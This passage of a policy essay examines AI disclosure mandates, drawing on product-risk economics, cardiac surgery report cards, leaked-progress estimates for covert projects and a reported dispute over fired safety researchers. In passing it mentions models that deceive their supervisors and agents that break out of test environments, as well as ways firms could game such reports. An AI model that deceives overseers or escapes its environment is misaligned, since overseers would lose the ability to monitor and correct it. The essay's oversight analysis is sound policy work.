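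If companies kept the evidence secret, people would still react to rumours and headlines. Arnold and Llerena observed that within days of the Hugging Face announcement, academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies were analysing the public facts and asking useful questions. Most readers don't have to understand the transcripts if several independent experts can explain them and correct one another's mistakes. Companies could make these explanations more reliable by publishing how many tests they ran, what share they monitored and how they define an incident. Rivals would learn little from this about how to build a better model.

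## How firms avoid disclosure, and what leaks to covert projects

A company that has to publish its failures may look for fewer of them. It can skip tests that might reveal problems, favour research that makes it look safe, or focus on work the law lets it keep private. Even when companies comply fully, the research they publish can help secret projects that follow no rules.

### Testing less

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) compares two rules for companies that don't yet know how dangerous their products are. Under mandatory disclosure, a company that tests its product must publish the result, while under voluntary disclosure it can keep a bad result to itself. Customers pay less for a product when its maker is silent, but they can't tell whether the company hid a bad result or never ran the test. This makes testing more attractive under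 the voluntary rule, so more companies test.

To see the size of the trade-off, suppose 300 companies each sell one product, and a customer would pay 100 for it if they knew it was safe. Half the products are unsafe, and each of those does 120 of harm to the customer. Testing costs 5 for a third of the companies, 20 for another third and 60 for the rest.

With mandatory disclosure, an untested product sells for 40, because customers subtract an average harm of 60. A company that tests has an even chance of selling at 100 or not selling at all, for an average of 50. The test adds only 10, so only the companies that can test for 5 do so. With voluntary disclosure, companies with bad results sell alongside companies that never tested, and the price of an unproven product falls to 10. A test then adds 45, because the company has an even chance of selling at 100 and can still sell at 10 if the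 result is bad.

| Rule | Companies that test | Products shown to be safe | Unsafe products sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| Mandatory disclosure | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Mandatory testing and disclosure | 300 | 150 | 0 |

In this case, mandatory disclosure halves the testing but still keeps more unsafe products off the market, because under voluntary disclosure 100 companies knowingly sell dangerous products. Polinsky and Shavell show that voluntary disclosure can be better in other cases. They also find that the two rules have the same effect if companies must compensate everyone they injure, since customers then have no reason to care about the test results. That finding wouldn't apply to an AI catastrophe that cost more than the developer could pay. Friehe and Schulte, in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, find that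 a company may test too little when it isn't liable for all the harm it causes.

Ding notes that a mandate may change which tests AI developers run, and cites a newer paper by Friehe and Schulte, *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risk Information* (2026). The paper compares how mandatory and voluntary disclosure affect testing, and considers liability, whether testing is observable, and whether the risks of different products are correlated.

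If everyone knows that a company ran a test, it can't conceal a bad result by staying silent, so it matters whether outsiders can observe testing. It also matters how closely companies' results are correlated, because one company's bad result is evidence about similar products. Frontier developers train similar models in similar ways, so a company might skip a test and wait for a rival to publish its result. A rival's bad result might also hurt a company that hasn't tested anything.

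Medical devices provide some evidence about the effects of this kind of news. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended an exemption for some types of device and released six million previously withheld reports of problems. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%. Companies were mostly responding to news about their competitors' products, and less to losing the ability to hide problems with their own. The study measured innovation, so it can't show whether companies also tested less.

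The best disclosure rule may depend on how much a company knows before it investigates. *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) models a company that can look for evidence of its supplier's effects on society and the environment. If the company starts out ignorant, the public learns most when the company can investigate in secret and choose what to publish. If the company already knows the truth, open investigation and compulsory disclosure work better.

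AI developers discover some risks in the course of ordinary work and others only by testing for them. A company that trains a model to write software will usually find out that the model is good at hacking, and a disclosure mandate shouldn't change that. But it may never learn that a model occasionally deceives its supervisors unless someone tests for it. For rare behaviour like this, a duty to disclose without a duty to test could discourage companies from testing and leave everyone knowing less.

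Requiring firms to test removes their choice not to, but existing requirements are often narrow. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A fixed list of AI tests would become outdated much faster, and developers could train their models to pass it. Developers would find it harder to prepare for an outside evaluator who could choose new tests.

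A duty to test everything is also expensive. In the example, it adds 8,000 to testing costs compared with mandatory disclosure alone, but saves customers only 2,000. It would be worthwhile only if each unsafe product also caused more than 60 in harm to people who didn't buy it. Such harm is the main worry about frontier AI, so the case for compulsory testing is stronger there than for most consumer goods.

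### Surgeons who turned away the sickest patients

Companies can also improve their published results by avoiding difficult cases. The best-measured example comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on how many patients died after coronary bypass operations at each hospital. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see risks that the official records left out.

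New York's published adjusted death rate for bypass patients fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, according to Hannan and colleagues (1994). Part of the drop came from changes in how patients' illnesses were recorded. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the recorded share of patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% within two years. Recording more illness raises the number of deaths the state expects, which makes a hospital's actual number look better.

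*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for changes in who received surgery. It compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere, using records from 1987 to 1994 for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. The study covered everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack as well as everyone who had a bypass. Hospitals can't choose who has a heart attack, so the data on that group also show what happened to patients whom surgeons turned away.

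After the report cards began, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to patients elsewhere. Their hospital costs in the year before surgery, a sign of how ill they had been, fell by about 4% to 5%. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, and the extra operations went to healthier patients. Sicker patients had worse outcomes, including more returns to hospital with heart failure, and treatment cost more overall. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

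Other evidence is more favourable. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients, compared with 19% nationally. But they counted only people who had the operation, so a shift towards healthier patients could explain some of the difference. Dranove and colleagues' study is better designed to detect such a shift, but it covers only two states and a few years after publication began.

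An AI developer has even more freedom to choose its cases than a surgeon does. If it must publish how often its agents break out of their test environments, it can give them easier tasks, test a weaker version of the model or classify a failure as a software bug. Regulators could copy the heart attack comparison by having evaluators examine a random sample of everything a company's agents did that month. The company would find it much harder to improve the results from that sample without improving how its agents behave.

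### Safety work for show

Regulators would struggle to spot the "safety theater" that the AI Futures Project warns of. A company that studies a harmless problem can call the work safety research and report the same budget as a company that investigates how its model misbehaves.

Reports required by disclosure rules in other fields may contain little information. Since 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risks. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026) analysed 3,440 of these reports and found that they varied in length, repetition and detail. Companies' size, finances and exposure to risk explained part of the variation, as did their peers' reports. An AI developer could similarly satisfy a vague disclosure requirement by copying the least revealing report in the industry.

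Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that letting companies judge what is material, meaning important to investors, encourages them to disclose too little and makes them hard to compare. Materiality also depends on a company's size, so an incident that a small developer would have to report might not be material for Google. The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation to require prompt reports of "material" changes in automated AI research could have the same weakness. Requiring companies to report fixed items, such as the number of tests they ran and the share of agents they monitored, leaves less room for judgment.

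More disclosure may at least help outsiders catch false claims. In *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct*, Wagner, Akyildirim and colleagues (2026) studied 53 countries that introduced rules on environmental, social and governance reporting at different times. After the rules began, outside monitors detected significantly more misleading statements, mainly in areas with stronger scrutiny and at larger, more visible companies. Companies may have made more misleading statements, but the concentration of cases where scrutiny was strongest suggests that better detection explains at least part of the rise.

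### Trade secrets and private data

Many disclosure laws, including California's, let companies leave trade secrets out of their reports, and companies can use that exception widely. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency analysed more than 39,000 reports that gas companies had filed about their fracking fluids. Companies had withheld about 11% of all ingredients as confidential, and more than 70% of the reports were missing at least one.

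Changing the form of the report can reduce withholding. Konschnik and Dayalu (2016) found that companies withheld ingredients much less often when they could list all the chemicals in a well together, without showing which commercial product each came from. An AI developer might likewise be more willing to report all the serious failures it found in a quarter if it didn't have to link each one to a particular training method. Regulators would still need the full version to investigate an accident.

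A company can also avoid disclosure by moving its discoveries into private data. Suppose it finds a better way to make a model plan ahead. It could write the method into its training code, which would be public under total research transparency, or it could use the method to generate thousands of worked examples and train an ordinary model on those. The code would then reveal very little, and much of the advantage would be in a dataset that the rules let the company keep private. Auditors could ask how the company made the dataset as well as how it used it.

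### Making concealment expensive

Auditors can check compliance only if companies keep records. Penalties for missing records must also be large compared with penalties for what the records might show. If a log would prove a violation that carries a $500 million penalty, and the fine for a missing log is $1 million, an unscrupulous company would rather get rid of the log.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, if a company ignores a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes its product was defective, according to Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026) in *Product Liability and Safety*. The company can try to disprove this, but hiding the evidence no longer helps it. The German draft would let courts demand testing materials and make a company compile new documents from information it controls, provided the demands are proportionate, according to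 McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*.

These powers apply only after someone has been injured and has a plausible claim. Courts also can't order a company to produce the results of a test nobody ran. The powers probably wouldn't help much with an internal model, because the company hasn't sold it to anyone. A disclosure law could extend the same principle by treating a missing safety log as evidence of an unsafe training run.

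Whistleblowers can reveal what the records leave out, but Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* finds that a seller may test too little because an employee could leak a bad result. The seller may also have a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can fix or withdraw a harmful product before the public notices. Whistleblower protection should therefore work better alongside a duty to test, which prevents a company from testing less to avoid leaks.

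Shallow outside audits can backfire. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could disclose private information after everyone had seen a related public signal. Participants disclosed less when the signal was favourable, and the people relying on them could end up knowing less than if there had been no signal. The loss was greatest when the signal was informative enough to change people's minds but too unreliable to replace the missing disclosure. A quick audit with a reassuring conclusion could similarly make it easier for a developer to say nothing more.

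### The dismissals at OpenAI

Audits also depend on employees who are willing to answer questions. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

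The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

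An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has good reasons to control some information, such as security weaknesses that a thief could use, even with a trusted evaluator. But if employees don't know which answers could get them fired, they will probably say as little as possible, and the evaluator will learn mainly what managers choose to show it.

California's whistleblower protection may not cover an employee who talks to an outside evaluator. It doesn't extend to reports made to outside evaluators, and an employee who answers routine questions may not be reporting a danger. Legislators could protect good-faith communication with approved evaluators who have agreed to keep secrets. The company and the evaluator could also agree in writing, before an investigation begins, which employees may speak freely and what they must leave out.

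### How much would reach a covert project?

A covert project is a secret AI programme that operates outside the rules, for instance one that a government hides in breach of a treaty. The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to such projects under its design for total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security, which confines researchers and auditors to the site. The group says it isn't expert in security and would welcome forecasts from people who are.

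The table applies these percentages to an invented example. It assumes that leaks work multiplicatively, so a covert project that gets half of a 100-fold improvement becomes ten times as efficient.

| Design | Estimated share that leaks | Covert project's gain if legal research improves algorithms 100-fold | Gain if legal research improves them fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 22-fold | 2.5-fold |
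| Filtered transparency | 47% | 9-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.9-fold | 1.2-fold |

A covert project would also have relatively little computing power. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, such a project has the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses around half of them for AI research, so the covert project has about 0.5% as much computing power for research as everyone else combined.

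With a 22-fold gain in efficiency, the covert project's chips could do the work of 11 million chips running the old algorithms. The legal projects would still be far ahead, which is reassuring if the danger is that a cheating country might dominate the others, but less so if the danger is a particular capability, such as designing a biological weapon. If that capability required the equivalent of 5 million chips, the covert project would reach it under total transparency but not under either of the other designs.

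### Why the AI Futures Project still prefers openness

The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because it is more worried about poor regulation than about covert projects. Under the secretive designs, a small group inside the site would have to judge which research was safe, and outsiders couldn't check its reasoning. The AI Futures Project also thinks it would be extremely difficult to keep algorithms from a determined government, since a person can memorise many of them.

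Its main defence is that the plan would limit algorithmic progress, leaving covert projects with fewer discoveries to copy. Most improvements would come from larger training runs, which a covert project couldn't carry out. In the table, a covert project gains 2.5-fold from total transparency if legal research improves algorithms only fourfold. That isn't much more than the 1.9-fold it would gain under the tightest security if legal research improved them 100-fold. The argument therefore depends on whether openness would help governments limit progress.

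When companies do improve their algorithms, the plan would steer them towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks and software designed for particular hardware. This makes leaks less useful, but it conflicts with the plan's aim of removing the reason to race through sharing. Improvements that are hard for a covert project to copy are probably hard for legal competitors to copy too, so companies would still have an exclusive advantage to compete for.

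Critics object that publication can't be undone. Someone might publish a method so efficient that it makes dangerous AI possible on modest hardware, or greatly improves models that people have already downloaded. And if the treaty collapsed, many more developers would be close to the frontier than before. Some critics therefore want to restrict advanced work to researchers with security clearance and make sharing it a serious crime. But if only the American and Chinese governments had an extremely efficient method, each could use it secretly and neither could easily check on the other.

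How much secrecy disclosure would remove also depends on how secure the research is now. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that AI laboratories are culturally and economically unable to adopt the security the technology needs, and that the government can't simply add it later because secure infrastructure takes years to build. If so, today's research is already leaking, and publishing it would give away less than the 14% figure for algorithmic security suggests. But publication would still give every government, company and criminal group the whole method at once, along with the experiments that show why it works, whereas a spy gets incomplete information and has to work out what matters.

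Foreign developers with few chips could benefit especially. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* says that the Chinese company DeepSeek became prominent with less computing power and a shorter lead time than its rivals, and suggests that better algorithms may offer Chinese developers another route to artificial general intelligence. A published method that halves the computing power needed for a task would help such a company as much as doubling its supply of chips for that task, so American export controls on chips would do less to hold it back.

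If only the United States required disclosure, Chinese developers could also use the disclosed research in projects that American regulators couldn't inspect. The monitoring in the AI Futures Project's plan is meant to prevent this.
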